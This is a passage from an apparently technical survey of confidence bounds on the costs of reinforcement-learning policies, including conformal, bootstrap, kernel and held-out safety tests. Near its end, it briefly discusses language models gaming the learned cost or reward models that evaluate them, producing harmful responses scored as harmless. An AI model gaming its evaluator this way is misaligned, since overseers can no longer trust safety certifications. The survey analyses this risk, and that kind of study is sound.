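If the new episode is exchangeable with the n calibration episodes, its cost stays within the limit with probability at least 95%. The guarantee holds even if the models are badly wrong, because a bad model leads to a large q. It requires at least 19 calibration episodes, for the same reason that 19 models were necessary earlier. But the exchangeability is now between real episodes, which is plausible if they come from the same policy and environment, rather than between the truth and a set of imperfect models.

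Each episode provides only one calibration score, even if it has 10,000 steps, because an unusual condition may affect all of them. The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With exactly 19 episodes, about 14% of calibration sets give a limit that is too low for more than 10% of future episodes. To be 95% confident that the limit holds for at least 95% of future episodes, an analyst needs 59 calibration episodes and has to use their highest score.

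Singh tried a related correction on the walking robot. The released model's disagreement had to be multiplied by 6.6 after one step, 31 after 100 steps and 42 after 368 steps, so no single factor could correct it. Singh therefore fitted a separate multiplier for each number of steps on nine episodes and checked it on the tenth. The share of errors within one standard deviation was close to the 68% target at every number of steps. But after 100 steps, only 84% of errors fell within two standard deviations, instead of 95%, because large errors were more common than under a normal distribution.

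That shortfall matters for safety because a 95% bound depends on the tail of the distribution. Calibrating directly at 95% would avoid assuming a normal distribution, but it requires 19 episodes and the dataset has ten. Results were mixed on episodes that the models had not seen in training. In the larger of two tests, the separate multipliers gave acceptable coverage in 72 of 180 checks, although average coverage across all the checks was close to the target.

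*UNIQ* (2026) uses conformal calibration to normalise the disagreement among value functions, because the scale of disagreement varies between tasks. This can make a penalty coefficient easier to transfer between tasks. The calibration does not by itself bound a policy's cost, because a conformal limit applies to a single new observation, whereas the cost value is an expectation.

The distinction matters when costs are rare. The earlier policy incurs a cost of 100 in one episode out of a hundred, so its cost value is 1. Suppose the models always predict a cost of 0 with a disagreement of 1. In 83% of calibration sets with 19 episodes, no cost occurs and the conformal limit is 0. That limit holds for 99% of future episodes, which is more than the guarantee requires, but it is not an upper bound on the cost value because it is below 1.

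Calibrating the penalty to cover the model's error on 95% of individual transitions doesn't solve this problem, because the transitions left out may be the ones with the highest costs. Suppose a model predicts 99% of steps perfectly but misses a cost of 10 on each of the rest. A penalty of zero meets the 95% requirement, but over 100 steps the model understates the expected cost by 10.

A conformal bound on the cost value itself would need whole policies as its calibration sample. An operator who had already deployed 19 policies and measured their true costs accurately could compute one score for each and apply the largest to a twentieth policy. The bound would hold with 95% probability if the new policy were exchangeable with the old ones. The new policy would not be exchangeable if, for example, it came from a more aggressive training method.

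### What changes with the policy

Held-out data from the log show how the model performs under the behaviour policy. Suppose that 4% of the logged transitions took place on icy roads, and that a calibrated penalty covers the model's error on every dry-road transition but on none of the icy ones. The penalty then covers 96% of the log, which meets a 95% target. If half of the target policy's transitions are on ice, coverage under that policy falls to 50%, and an ordinary calibration check would not reveal the shortfall.

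The distribution-correction ratio limits how much coverage can fall. If the target policy visits no situation more than w times as often as the log does, the share of uncovered transitions can grow by at most a factor of w. In the example, the ratio on ice is 0.5/0.04 = 12.5, which raises the uncovered share from 4% to 50%. With a nominal level of 95% and a ratio of 20 or more, the uncovered share could reach 100%, so no coverage is guaranteed.

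If the analyst knows the ratios, weighted conformal prediction can restore the guarantee by weighting each calibration score in proportion to its ratio. But the new observation also has a weight, and if it exceeds 5% of the total, the 95% limit is infinite. For example, with 100 calibration observations of weight 1 and a new one of weight 10, the new one has 10/110, or 9%, of the total. The infinite limit correctly reflects that the log contains too little relevant data. In practice, the analyst has to estimate the ratios, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates are, as it does for the doubly robust and empirical-likelihood bounds.

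Weighting cannot help with an action that never appears in the log, because there is no calibration error to reweight. The safe default is still to assign the action the maximum cost. Any smaller value needs evidence from outside the log, such as a physical limit on the damage it could do or a supervised trial.

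## Measured coverage rates and how to read them

Most of the bounds described so far reach their nominal coverage only with unlimited data and under assumptions that an analyst can rarely check. Experiments can show how often a bound holds with a realistic amount of data, but only on tasks where the experimenter knows the policy's true cost. Most published experiments test intervals for reward rather than cost, and some use too few repetitions to distinguish a valid bound from a poor one.

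### Counting how often a bound holds

The experimenter chooses a simulated task, a behaviour policy and a target policy, and runs the target policy enough times that its average cost is practically equal to its true cost. The behaviour policy then generates many separate logs. The experimenter computes the bound on each log and counts how many bounds are at least as high as the true cost. Each repetition needs a new log, so two thousand bootstrap resamples of one log, or five networks trained on it from different starting points, still count as one repetition.

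The "true" value has its own error. If a policy incurs a cost of 100 in one episode out of a hundred, its cost value is 1, but an average over 1,000 runs has a standard error of 0.31. If that average is 0.7, the experimenter will count an upper bound of 0.8 as a success even though it is below 1. A million runs reduce the standard error to 0.01.

The number of bounds that hold follows a binomial distribution. With M datasets and a true coverage rate p, the measured rate has a standard error of

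√( p(1 − p) / M ).

For p = 0.95 and 200 datasets, the standard error of the measured coverage rate is 1.5 percentage points. The last column of the table gives the chance of accepting a bound as valid when it fails twice as often as it should.

| Datasets | Standard error at 95% | Chance that a true rate of 90% shows as 95% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.7 points | 59% |
| 50 | 3.1 points | 11% |
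| 100 | 2.2 points | 6% |
| 200 | 1.5 points | 0.8% |

In a study with five independent datasets, a method whose true coverage rate is 80% has a 0.8⁵ = 33% chance of producing a bound that covers the policy's true cost on all five. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 55%, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit.

### Width, and the side on which an interval misses

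A coverage rate is hard to interpret without the width of the interval or, for an upper bound, its margin above the true cost. If the cost limit is 25 and a policy's true cost is 15, a bound with a typical margin of 20 may hold 99% of the time, but it will almost always reject this safe policy. A bound with a typical margin of 3 will usually accept it. The median width or margin is more informative than the average, because one interval of width 10,000 among 99 of width 5 raises the average to about 105 and leaves the median at 5. A narrow interval is better only if it also covers the true value at its stated rate.

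Most papers report how often a two-sided interval contains the true value, which can hide how often the upper bound falls below the true cost. Suppose the target policy itself produced 300 one-step episodes, each with a 2% chance of a cost of 1, and the analyst computes the usual normal 95% interval. The interval contains the true cost in 93.1% of such datasets. An experiment with 200 datasets could not reliably distinguish this from 95%.

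But the interval is too low far more often than it is too high. It lies entirely below the true cost in 6.0% of logs and entirely above it in 0.8%, when each should happen 2.5% of the time. The one-sided 95% upper bound is too low in 14.8% of logs. It adds 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96, so it also falls below the true cost when the log contains exactly three costs. An operator who read "93% coverage" in a paper and then used the one-sided bound would get 85% coverage.

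### Kostrikov and Nachum's comparison

Kostrikov and Nachum tested their bootstrap on Frozen Lake, the slippery grid on which Dai and colleagues also tested CoinDICE. The target policy was close to optimal, and the behaviour policy was the same except that it took random actions 20% of the time. They report values of about 0.0007 for the target policy and 0.0002 for the behaviour policy, after multiplying by 1 − γ with γ = 0.999. So the target policy reaches the goal in roughly 70% of episodes and the behaviour policy in roughly 20%.

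Across 200 datasets per setting, the plain bootstrap's coverage was typically below the nominal level. The shortfall was severe with fewer than 50 episodes, but coverage approached the nominal level as the log grew. Adding reward noise of 0.25 standard deviations brought coverage close to nominal even on small logs, but caused slight over-coverage.

That improvement is surprisingly large, given that the same noise widened the bound by only about 2% in the earlier one-step problem. The noise probably helps more here because almost every transition on Frozen Lake has a reward of 0, so it adds variation that ordinary resampling lacks. Adding noise still fails when no logged episode reaches the goal, which happens in about 11% of ten-episode logs if each episode has a 20% chance of success.

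The comparison included five other methods. Four combined importance weighting with a bootstrap, a t-test, Hoeffding's inequality or an empirical Bernstein inequality, and the fifth was a doubly robust bootstrap. According to Kostrikov and Nachum, the coverage of all five was mostly far above or far below the nominal level. The two concentration inequalities hold at every sample size, so any large error in their coverage must be towards covering too often. Kostrikov and Nachum suggest that reward noise might also help the doubly robust bootstrap, but they did not test this.

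The next experiments used three simulated robots: Reacher (an arm), HalfCheetah (a runner) and Hopper. The target policy was well trained, and its actions varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1. The behaviour policy's actions varied with a standard deviation of 0.5 or 0.75. Each network trained for a million steps, and the computation required limited the comparison to these three tasks. The results come from only five random seeds.

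With ten logged trajectories, the plain FQE bootstrap gave highly variable intervals that often missed the true value, especially on Reacher. More reward noise improved coverage but sometimes widened the intervals. Weight decay was essential, because without it some FQE intervals fell outside the range of the plots. For the learned models, Kostrikov and Nachum also clipped every simulated state and reward to the range seen in the log. Without weight decay and clipping, the intervals diverged, and even with both, some missed the true value, for instance on HalfCheetah. FQE did better than the learned models, and both did much better than bootstrapped importance weighting. The doubly robust bootstrap did even worse, so the plots omit it.

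Clipping and weight decay could both make an upper bound on cost too low. Clipping caps each simulated step's cost at the highest logged cost, so if every logged cost is zero, the model can never predict a positive one. Weight decay pulls predictions towards zero, which represents the average logged reward because Kostrikov and Nachum rescale rewards to have a mean of zero. If costs were rescaled the same way, weight decay would pull predictions towards the behaviour policy's average cost, which is too low if the target policy is more dangerous.

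The robot results are also weaker evidence than the Frozen Lake results. For each end of the interval, the plots show the median and quartiles over five seeds. If the median upper end is above the true value, at least three of the five upper ends are too. Even if every seed used a fresh log, a bound that holds only 60% of the time would produce such a median in 68% of studies.

Kostrikov and Nachum also tried what they call naive ensembling, which trains several models on the whole log without resampling or bias correction. They report that it gave poor confidence intervals in their initial experiments. They give no figures, but they were testing intervals for a policy's value, whereas Singh and most others who tested ensemble disagreement compared it with errors in predicted states.

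### What a finite-sample guarantee costs

Bounds that hold at every sample size show how much data the approximate methods save. The inequality of Thomas and colleagues caps every importance-weighted return at a threshold c. They use a twentieth of the trajectories to choose c and compute the bound on the rest. With n remaining trajectories, an average capped return Ȳ and a sample variance V, the lower bound is

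L = Ȳ − √( 2V log(2/δ) / n ) − 7c log(2/δ) / ( 3(n − 1) ).

Without a cap, c would have to be the largest possible weighted return. On the 100,000 mountain-car trajectories described earlier, the uncapped version gave a lower bound of −129,703, compared with 0.154 for a cap of around 100. Anderson's inequality, which depends on the largest return in the sample instead of the largest possible one, gave 0.055.

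Thomas and colleagues also simulated visitors to a large company's website, using a model built from real data. A policy chooses between two groups of advertisements up to 20 times per visitor and earns a reward of 1 for each click. Visitors click in about 0.4% of steps. The behaviour policy averages 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the target policy 0.086. The 95% lower bound for the target policy was 0.077 with 2 million trajectories, just enough to show an improvement over the behaviour policy, and 0.0803 with 5 million.

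If the company had run the target policy itself, a normal approximation would have given a bound of 0.077 after about 3,000 visitors, assuming that clicks are roughly independent. The guaranteed inequality would have needed about 12,000. Importance weighting, rather than the guarantee, therefore accounts for most of the 2 million trajectories. Hanna and colleagues consider this too much data to require in fields such as robotics, where data are scarce.

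An upper bound on an equally rare cost would need even more data. A visitor who never clicks contributes 0 to the average, whatever the importance weight. But after the safe conversion to R = 1 − C/C_max, an episode without a cost contributes its full weight, so variation in the weights loosens the bound even if no costs occur. Converting back to cost then multiplies the margin by C_max, which is 20 here. If the weights have a standard deviation of only 1, the square-root term alone adds 0.038 with 2 million trajectories, almost half of a cost value of 0.086.

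### Kernel Bellman bounds

A second family of guaranteed bounds avoids importance weights and works with an unknown behaviour policy. Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, introduced the idea, and Feng, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-policy Evaluation*, sharpened it. Take any candidate Q for the target policy's cost-to-go and compute its error on each logged transition,

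e_i = Q(s_i, a_i) − c_i − γQ(s′_i, a′_i),

where the target policy picks a′_i. For the true cost-to-go, these errors average zero at every state-action pair. The kernel Bellman loss measures how far a candidate is from this:

ℒ(Q) = √( (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j e_i k(x_i, x_j) e_j ).

The kernel k is a similarity score between state-action pairs, equal to 1 for identical pairs and close to 0 for distant ones. The loss is therefore large if similar transitions tend to have errors of the same sign. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss of the true cost-to-go is at most

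ε = R √( 2 log(2/δ) / n ),

where R is the largest error that the true function could have on a single transition. The upper bound on J_C(π) is the highest expected starting cost of any function in a chosen class whose loss is at most ε.

The inequality holds even if the behaviour policy changes over time and reacts to earlier outcomes, and even if successive transitions depend on one another. It does require each outcome to depend only on the recorded state and action, which would rule out the delivery robots with unrecorded loose wheels. The upper bound takes the highest cost among the candidates, so an action missing from the log gets the highest cost that the class allows, whereas CoinDICE's upper bound gives it the lowest.

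The weak point of the guarantee is its assumption that the class of functions contains the true cost-to-go. Feng and colleagues (2021) call this assumption "un-checkable". A statistical test can reject a class in which no function fits the log, but it cannot confirm that a class contains the true cost-to-go. The class still has to be restricted, because they prove that the bound is otherwise infinite unless the log contains practically every possible starting state. Their experiments use smooth functions with a limit on how strongly they can vary. A cost that jumps at the edge of a cliff could violate that limit.

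We can compare these guarantees using the earlier rare-cost example. The behaviour policy takes action B in 10% of episodes, every logged use of B was harmless, and the operator wants to certify a limit of 0.01 at the 95% level. For the kernel bounds, we assume k is 1 for identical actions and 0 for different ones.

| Bound | Logged episodes needed |
|---|---|
| Exact binomial bound | 3,000 |
| Hoeffding's inequality on the uses of B | 150,000 |
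| Capped importance-weighted returns | 700,000 |
| Kernel Bellman bound, 2021 version | 7.4 million |
| Kernel Bellman bound, 2020 version | 15 trillion |

The last figure is so large because the tolerance in the 2020 version shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the tolerance takes 16 times as much data. The exact bound needs the least data here, but it applies only to complete runs of the target policy, whereas the kernel bounds can use single transitions from long episodes. All five bounds stay above 0 on a log without costs, whereas a bootstrap of the same log would give a bound of 0.

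On smooth control tasks, the kernel bounds need far less data than the table suggests. Feng and colleagues (2020) used logs of 20 episodes with 50 or 100 steps each, on a pendulum task and a version of mountain car. In plots averaged over 50 trials, the nominal 90% interval contained the true value and narrowed as the log grew. It also narrowed when they described the value function with fewer features, but they point out that a smaller function class is more likely to exclude the true function.

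The same paper uses the loss to check an existing estimate, such as the output of FQE. If the loss is above the tolerance, the estimate is detectably wrong, and the method searches for the smallest correction that brings the loss within the tolerance. This can reveal a bias that every bootstrap refit repeats. A low loss is weaker evidence, since an estimate can fit the logged transitions well and still be wrong elsewhere.

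In 2021, Feng and colleagues tested the sharper bound on a pendulum, CartPole and a simulator of diabetes treatment. With 5,000 transitions on the pendulum task, the interval almost never missed the true value, even at nominal levels that allowed many misses. They conclude that the bound is very conservative, partly because it allows for the worst case and partly because they chose cautious settings. The interval's width shrank roughly like 1/√n with sample size n. Intervals from importance weighting with a concentration inequality were much wider.

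They also ran the FQE bootstrap of Kostrikov and Nachum. Its intervals were narrower than their own but missed the true value much more often than the permitted 10% of the time. In one setting, the intervals missed in all 50 trials, which puts the true coverage rate there below 6%. If the intervals have roughly the right width, chance variation between logs can't plausibly explain this, so the fitted function was probably biased in the same way each time.

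The same method thus did well in one paper and failed completely in one setting of another. The papers used different tasks, and different people tuned the networks. Researchers know their own method best and may spend less effort on the alternatives, so a comparison by people with no method of their own would be more convincing.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons still come from researchers proposing a method. *PERRY* combines a real log with artificial trajectories from a generative model. One of its two methods averages the returns of the artificial trajectories and uses the real ones to correct the bias. *PERRY* tests both methods on inventory management, robot control, sepsis treatment and real hospital records, and reports that their intervals consistently covered the true values, unlike those of earlier methods. The simulated tasks are stronger evidence than the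 hospital records, because nobody can run a new treatment policy on past patients to find its true value.

The other method in *PERRY* estimates the value for a given starting state. It takes the simulated average and adds a conformal band for the difference between a real and a simulated return. Like the conformal limits in the previous section, this band applies to single episodes, so it doesn't bound the cost value when costs are rare.

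Wang and colleagues likewise tested their own method, and only on small tabular problems. The survey *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* sorts the available intervals into four families: concentration inequalities, normal approximations, bootstraps and empirical likelihood. A limited search for comparisons from 2025 and 2026 found no independent test that compared these families, and none that measured coverage for safety costs instead of rewards.

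The reward experiments are easier to apply to costs if we count events instead of episodes. On Frozen Lake, a log of 50 episodes contains about ten arrivals at the goal, and the plain bootstrap's severe shortfall in coverage occurred in smaller logs. If one episode in a hundred has a cost, a log needs about 1,000 episodes to contain ten costs. The normal upper bound shows a similar pattern when each episode has a 2% chance of a cost of 1. Its coverage rate is 64% with 50 episodes (one expected cost), 85% with 300 episodes (six expected costs), and 93% with 500 episodes (ten expected costs).

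## Bounding the cost of a policy trained against the bound

The coverage rates in the last section describe target policies that the experimenters fixed before generating the logs. An operator usually trains many policies on one log and wants to deploy one with a low upper bound computed from that same log. A bound can be low because the policy's true cost is low or because the estimate is too low by chance, and choosing the lowest bound favours both. The chosen policy's bound can therefore have a coverage rate far below 95%, even if each candidate's bound has exactly 95% coverage on its own.

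### Twenty unsafe policies

Suppose a company has 20 candidate policies, all with true costs just above a limit of 25, and estimates each cost with a standard error of 3. A policy passes the usual test if its estimate plus 1.645 standard errors is below the limit, and each of these policies has a 5% chance of passing. If the errors are independent, at least one passes with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The lowest of the 20 estimates is on average 1.87 standard errors below the true cost, at about 19.4. This gives an upper bound of 24.3, which is below the limit, so the company deploys an unsafe policy.

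The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, δ falls from 0.05 to 0.05/20 = 0.0025, the multiplier rises from 1.645 to 2.81, and the chance that any unsafe candidate passes is at most 5%. The 5% limit holds even if the errors are dependent, as they usually are when all the estimates come from one log. The last column of the table shows how much more data the company needs to keep the margin as small as it was for a single policy.

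| Candidates | Multiplier | Data needed for the same margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.645 | 1× |
| 20 | 2.81 | 2.9× |
| 1,000 | 3.89 | 5.6× |
| 1,000,000 | 5.33 | 10.5× |

The correction widens the bound only slowly as candidates are added, but it assumes that the bound is accurate far out in the tail. When costs are rare, the normal approximation is already poor at the 95% level, and if no sampled episode has a cost, the bound is 0 whatever the multiplier. The exact binomial bound still works, but it needs 597 harmless episodes from each of the 20 candidates to certify a limit of 0.01, compared with 299 for a single policy.

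### Gradient training as a much larger search

Bonferroni's correction also requires a list of candidates that the company drew up without looking at the log, and gradient training has no such list. The divisor has to be the number of policies that training could have produced, rather than the number of training steps, because a different log would have led to different policies at each step. A small network with 1,000 parameters of 32 bits each has 2^32,000 possible settings, for which the multiplier would be about 211. Sharper theories treat nearly identical policies as one, but their guarantees can still be vacuous at realistic sample sizes, as CoinDICE's finite-sample guarantee was.

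An example shows why selection causes such large errors when a policy consists of many separate choices. A delivery robot passes 100 junctions and can turn left or right at each. Either turn has an expected cost of 0.3, so every policy has a true cost of 30. The estimated cost of each turn has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.15. For a policy fixed in advance, the errors partly cancel, and the estimated total has a standard error of 1.5.

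An optimiser that picks the turn with the lower estimated cost at every junction lowers its total estimate by about 0.085 each time through chance alone. These reductions add up to 8.5, so the chosen policy's estimate is about 21.5 and its nominal 95% bound is about 24.0, under the limit of 25. The bound almost never covers the true cost of 30. Minimising the upper bound instead of the estimate would select the same policy, because every policy's bound is the same distance above its estimate. Bootstrapping the chosen policy's estimate doesn't help either, because the resamples come from the same log, including the errors that lowered the estimate.

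A bound that holds for all policies at once stays valid whichever one the optimiser selects. Correcting for all 2^100 possible routes takes a multiplier of 11.7, which gives a bound of 39. The penalties of Jin and colleagues also give a valid bound for any policy, because they must cover the error of every state-action pair simultaneously. Covering all 200 turns takes a penalty of 0.52 per junction, which raises the bound to 74. Both bounds are safe, but a policy with a true cost of 15 would be unlikely to pass either.

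### How COptiDICE constrains an upper cost value

COptiDICE is the clearest example of training against an upper bound on cost. Lee and colleagues first set up a version without the bound. It looks for distribution-correction ratios ω(s,a) that maximise

E_D[ ω(s,a) r ] − α E_D[ f(ω(s,a)) ],

subject to the flow equation and to the constraint E_D[ω(s,a)c] ≤ (1 − γ)b. The term with f keeps the new policy close to the data, and a smaller α lets it move further away. No target policy appears in the problem, because the ratios determine the policy.

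One Lagrange multiplier, λ, enforces the cost limit. Another, ν(s), enforces the flow equation and acts as a value function. Define the advantage

e(s,a) = r − λc + γE[ν(s′)] − ν(s).

For f(x) = ½(x − 1)², the best ratio is then

ω(s,a) = max( 0, 1 + e(s,a)/α ).

With α = 0.1, a transition with an advantage of 0.2 gets three times its weight in the log, and one with an advantage of −0.2 gets no weight. This formula makes the method practical because the learner only has to minimise over ν and λ.

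To guard against estimation error, Lee and colleagues replace the cost estimate in the constraint with an upper cost value. An imaginary adversary reweights the n logged transitions to make the policy look as expensive as possible:

U = max_p Σ_i p_i ω(s_i,a_i) c_i.

The weights p must stay within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ε from equal weights, and the reweighted data must still satisfy the flow equation. This problem has an equivalent form without constraints on p:

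U = min over τ ≥ 0 and χ of τ log( (1/n) Σ_i exp(ℓ_i/τ) ) + τε,

ℓ_i = ω(s,a)( c + γχ(s′) − χ(s) ) + (1 − γ)χ(s₀).

The function χ has the same role as the fitted cost-to-go Q in CoinDICE. When ε = 0, the weights stay equal and U is the ordinary estimate.

Training updates everything together. Each gradient step draws a batch of transitions and makes four changes.

1. It adjusts ν, and with it the ratios ω, to raise the penalised reward r − λc.
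2. It adjusts τ and χ to bring the formula for U closer to its minimum.
3. It raises λ if U exceeds (1 − γ)b and lowers λ otherwise.
4. It trains the policy network to imitate the logged actions, weighting each by ω.

U contains the logarithm of an average over all logged transitions, which Lee and colleagues approximate with batches of about 1,024 transitions. Because the logarithm is concave, the approximation is too low on average, which is the unsafe direction for an upper bound. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this bias but found that the approximation worked well in practice. The bias could be large when costs are rare. If one transition in 10,000 has a cost, about nine batches out of ten contain none.

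The last step adds another gap because the constraint applies to the ratios, but the operator deploys a network that may imitate them imperfectly.

### Why no confidence level comes with it

CoinDICE, which inspired the upper cost value, bounds the cost of one given policy and solves for that policy's ratios again under each reweighting. COptiDICE keeps the ratios fixed at those from the reward optimisation. This removes a nested optimisation, but it can shrink the set of environments that the adversary can reach.

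In the earlier example of the machine that runs fast or slow, the adversary raises the cost by making the machine hot more often. CoinDICE can do this by giving more weight to the transitions from cool to hot and letting the ratio for hot states rise. With the ratio fixed, the adversary must also give more weight to the transitions that start from hot states, which uses up part of the allowed divergence. Fixing the ratio therefore gives a lower upper bound for the same radius in this example.

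The radius has no fixed relation to a confidence level. Under CoinDICE's theory with plain Kullback–Leibler divergence, a one-sided 95% bound from n independent observations requires ε = 1.35/n. In their tabular experiments, Lee and colleagues used 0.1/N, where N is the number of trajectories. This adds only 0.45 standard errors (a nominal level of 67%) if each trajectory counts as one observation, but 3.2 standard errors (a nominal level of 99.9%) if each step of a 50-step trajectory counts as an independent observation. The actual level depends on how strongly the steps are related.

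Even with the right radius, the bound would not be guaranteed to hold for the final policy, because CoinDICE's theorem assumes a policy fixed in advance. COptiDICE instead uses the same logged data to choose the ratios and to bound their cost.

### What the upper bound achieved

The tabular test problems had 50 states and four actions, one of which always had zero cost, so some policy always met the limit. As described in the first section, only the version with the upper bound generally met the limit when the behaviour policy violated it. This also held when Lee and colleagues varied the limit from 0.08 to 0.12 and when they mixed logs from a safe and an unsafe behaviour policy.

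The experiments also included four simulated control tasks. The average cost per step had to stay below 0.1 for pole balancing and a two-legged walker, and below 0.3 for a four-legged robot and a humanoid. Although 80% of the logged trajectories satisfied the constraint, the version without the upper bound violated it frequently, and more often than the version with the bound. On the walker, the bound still reduced violations when only 50% or 20% of the trajectories were safe.

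The paper shows the costs only in plots, so the size of the improvement is hard to state. The plots also show average costs, not the share of policies over the limit. For example, if the policies' costs are roughly normal with an average of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.02, 31% of the policies exceed a limit of 0.1. The robot results are averages of only five runs.

In *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025) compared policies trained with several methods, including their own, CORSDICE, on 38 tasks. They divided each policy's cost by the limit, so values above 1 are violations.

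| Benchmark | Tasks | Imitating all trajectories | Imitating safe trajectories | COptiDICE | CORSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 21 | 2.36 | 0.68 | 1.78 | 0.71 |
| Bullet Safety Gym | 8 | 1.35 | 0.84 | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| MetaDrive | 9 | 1.41 | 0.18 | 1.58 | 0.85 |

COptiDICE exceeded the cost limit on 25 of the 38 tasks, by a factor of six on one of them. However, Kim and colleagues describe the method as constraining the ordinary cost estimate, so they may well have tested the version without the upper bound. If so, their results show how badly the ordinary estimate can fail when a policy is optimised against it, but not how much the upper bound would have helped.

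### When the learned ratios stop measuring cost

The upper cost value also depends on ω being a true distribution-correction ratio. Kim and colleagues found that a popular change to the training method breaks this requirement.

Newer relatives of COptiDICE use semi-gradient updates, which treat the value of the next state as a constant, as deep Q-learning does. This makes training more stable and raises rewards on large problems, but ν no longer enforces the flow equation. Kim and colleagues prove that, for the version they analyse, the learned ratios average 1 over the behaviour policy's actions in every state. The ratios are therefore policy corrections, π(a|s)/π_D(a|s), where π_D is the behaviour policy. They account for the new policy's different actions but not for the different states those actions lead to.

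In the earlier example, the machine's true cost value is 1.4 when it always runs fast, because it spends 14% of its discounted time hot. Suppose the behaviour policy runs fast half the time in every state, and hot, fast steps make up 5% of the log. The policy correction for those steps is 2, which gives an average cost of 0.10 per step and an estimated cost value of 1.0. With a limit of 1.2, the policy wrongly passes. A longer log would not change this, because the estimate assumes that the machine is hot as often as it was under the behaviour policy.

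Kim and colleagues repair the estimate by solving a second problem for the missing state ratio and multiplying the two. They measured the error on discounted returns, not costs, for three simulated robots:

| Ratios | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy corrections alone | 90.6 | 87.6 | 111.6 |
| With the state ratio added | 20.7 | 26.4 | 9.2 |

The repair removes most of the error. The original full-gradient method did not have the problem in a small tabular test, where its ratios satisfied the flow equation. However, it can assign zero weight to every action in a state, which leaves the policy untrained there.

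CORSDICE uses the repaired estimate in its constraint and stayed below the limit on all 38 tasks. On three of them, its cost was 0.98 or 0.99 of the limit. Since the method adds no safety margin, chance errors should have pushed some results over. The researchers may have avoided this by tuning the method using measured costs, which an operator cannot do before the first deployment.

### A held-out safety test

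A simpler remedy for selection is to test the finished policy on data not used to choose it. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, uses such a test. Thomas and other colleagues later generalised the idea to Seldonian algorithms, which return an unsafe solution with probability at most δ. The usual design has three steps.

1. Split the log into a selection set and a safety set.
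2. Train a candidate policy on the selection set by any method.
3. Compute an upper bound on its cost from the safety set. Return the candidate if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The candidate policy is fixed before the safety set is used, so the bound keeps its nominal level no matter how many policies were searched during training. An operator who gets "No Solution Found" normally keeps the current policy, which counts as safe in the theory.

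In the junction example, a safety set containing half the log gives a standard error of 2.1. The estimate now centres on the true cost of 30, and the bound is typically 33.5. The bound falls below a limit of 25, allowing the policy to pass, in about one in 30,000 logs.

Testing only on held-out data makes good policies more likely to fail. A policy with a true cost of 20 would pass 95% of the time if it could be tested on the whole log, but it passes 76% of the time with half the log held out and 44% with a fifth held out. Holding out more data leaves less for training. When costs are rare, the safety set alone has to meet the minimum sample size. In the earlier rare-cost example, certifying a limit of 0.01 takes about 3,000 logged episodes, so an analyst who holds out a fifth of the log needs about 15,000 in total.

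The test corrects for choosing a policy that looked good by chance, but not for errors that both halves of the log share. If a dangerous action appears in neither half, a method that assigns it zero cost will do so on both. A cost model that ignores icy roads will also repeat its error on both halves. Training makes such errors more dangerous, because an optimiser that minimises a biased estimate tends to select the policies whose cost the estimate understates most.

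### What repeated testing does

The guarantee covers only one test, but an operator whose candidate fails will be tempted to adjust the training and try again. If twenty independent attempts all produce unsafe candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, as before. Collecting a fresh safety set for each attempt does not prevent this, because each test still has a 5% chance of error.

An operator can account for repeated tests by dividing δ among them. If δ = 0.05 and five tests are planned, each test gets 0.01 and has a multiplier of 2.33. If the number of tests is unknown, the first can use δ/2, the next δ/4, and so on, so that the total never exceeds δ. The multiplier then reaches 3.9 by the tenth test.

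Reusing one safety set in this way is valid only if the operator learns nothing from a failed test except that it failed. The second candidate then depends only on the selection set and the fact that the first candidate failed, so it can be treated as fixed in advance. If the operator also sees which cases were costly, or how far the bound was above the limit, they can fit later candidates to the peculiarities of the safety set, which in effect is training on it.

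### A safety test for language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) apply this design to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They train a reward model on human judgements of which of two responses is more helpful, and a cost model on judgements of which is more harmful. The language model then learns to maximise the reward while keeping its average cost score below a threshold.

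During training, the constraint uses the average score plus an inflated margin. This margin is four times the usual t-test margin for a training batch, plus twice the margin for the safety set. The inflation allows for the many candidates that training evaluates and makes the final model more likely to pass. The guarantee comes from a t-test on held-out prompts, or from Hoeffding's inequality if the scores are bounded, and does not depend on the inflation. The t-test assumes that the average score is normally distributed, and both methods assume that users' prompts resemble the held-out ones.

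This problem is easier than the offline one in that the new model can answer the held-out prompts before deployment, so the test needs no importance weights or model of the environment. In one experiment, 4,000 prompts were enough for the safety set, compared with 72,000 for training.

To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials with δ = 0.1 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and none returned an unsafe model. If the trials were independent, zero failures in 30 would put the true failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, which only just supports the claim of 10%. But the trials resampled one dataset, so they were not fully independent. Every candidate also passed the safety test, and none was unsafe, so the experiment shows that the cautious training produced models with low cost scores but not whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

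A further experiment lowered the threshold from 0 to −12, with one run at each of five values. The method met all five, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method that constrains the plain average, failed at −9 and −12.

The certified quantity is a learned model's score, not harm itself. The cost model's training loss depends only on the difference in score between two responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score leaves the loss unchanged but turns an average of −5 into 5, so a threshold of 0 has no natural meaning. Safe RLHF adds loss terms that push the scores of harmful responses up and those of harmless ones down, but Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out.

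The language model also trains against the cost model that later evaluates it. If it learns to write harmful responses that the cost model scores as harmless, testing on held-out prompts will not expose this. In a mildly encouraging outside check on 100 new prompts, GPT-4 rated the method's responses less harmful than Safe RLHF's 46 times and more harmful 29 times.

### Conservative training and reward-model ensembles

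*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model optimising an imperfect learned score exploits the score more when its policy stays close to familiar behaviour. Many researchers expect such a policy to exploit the score less.

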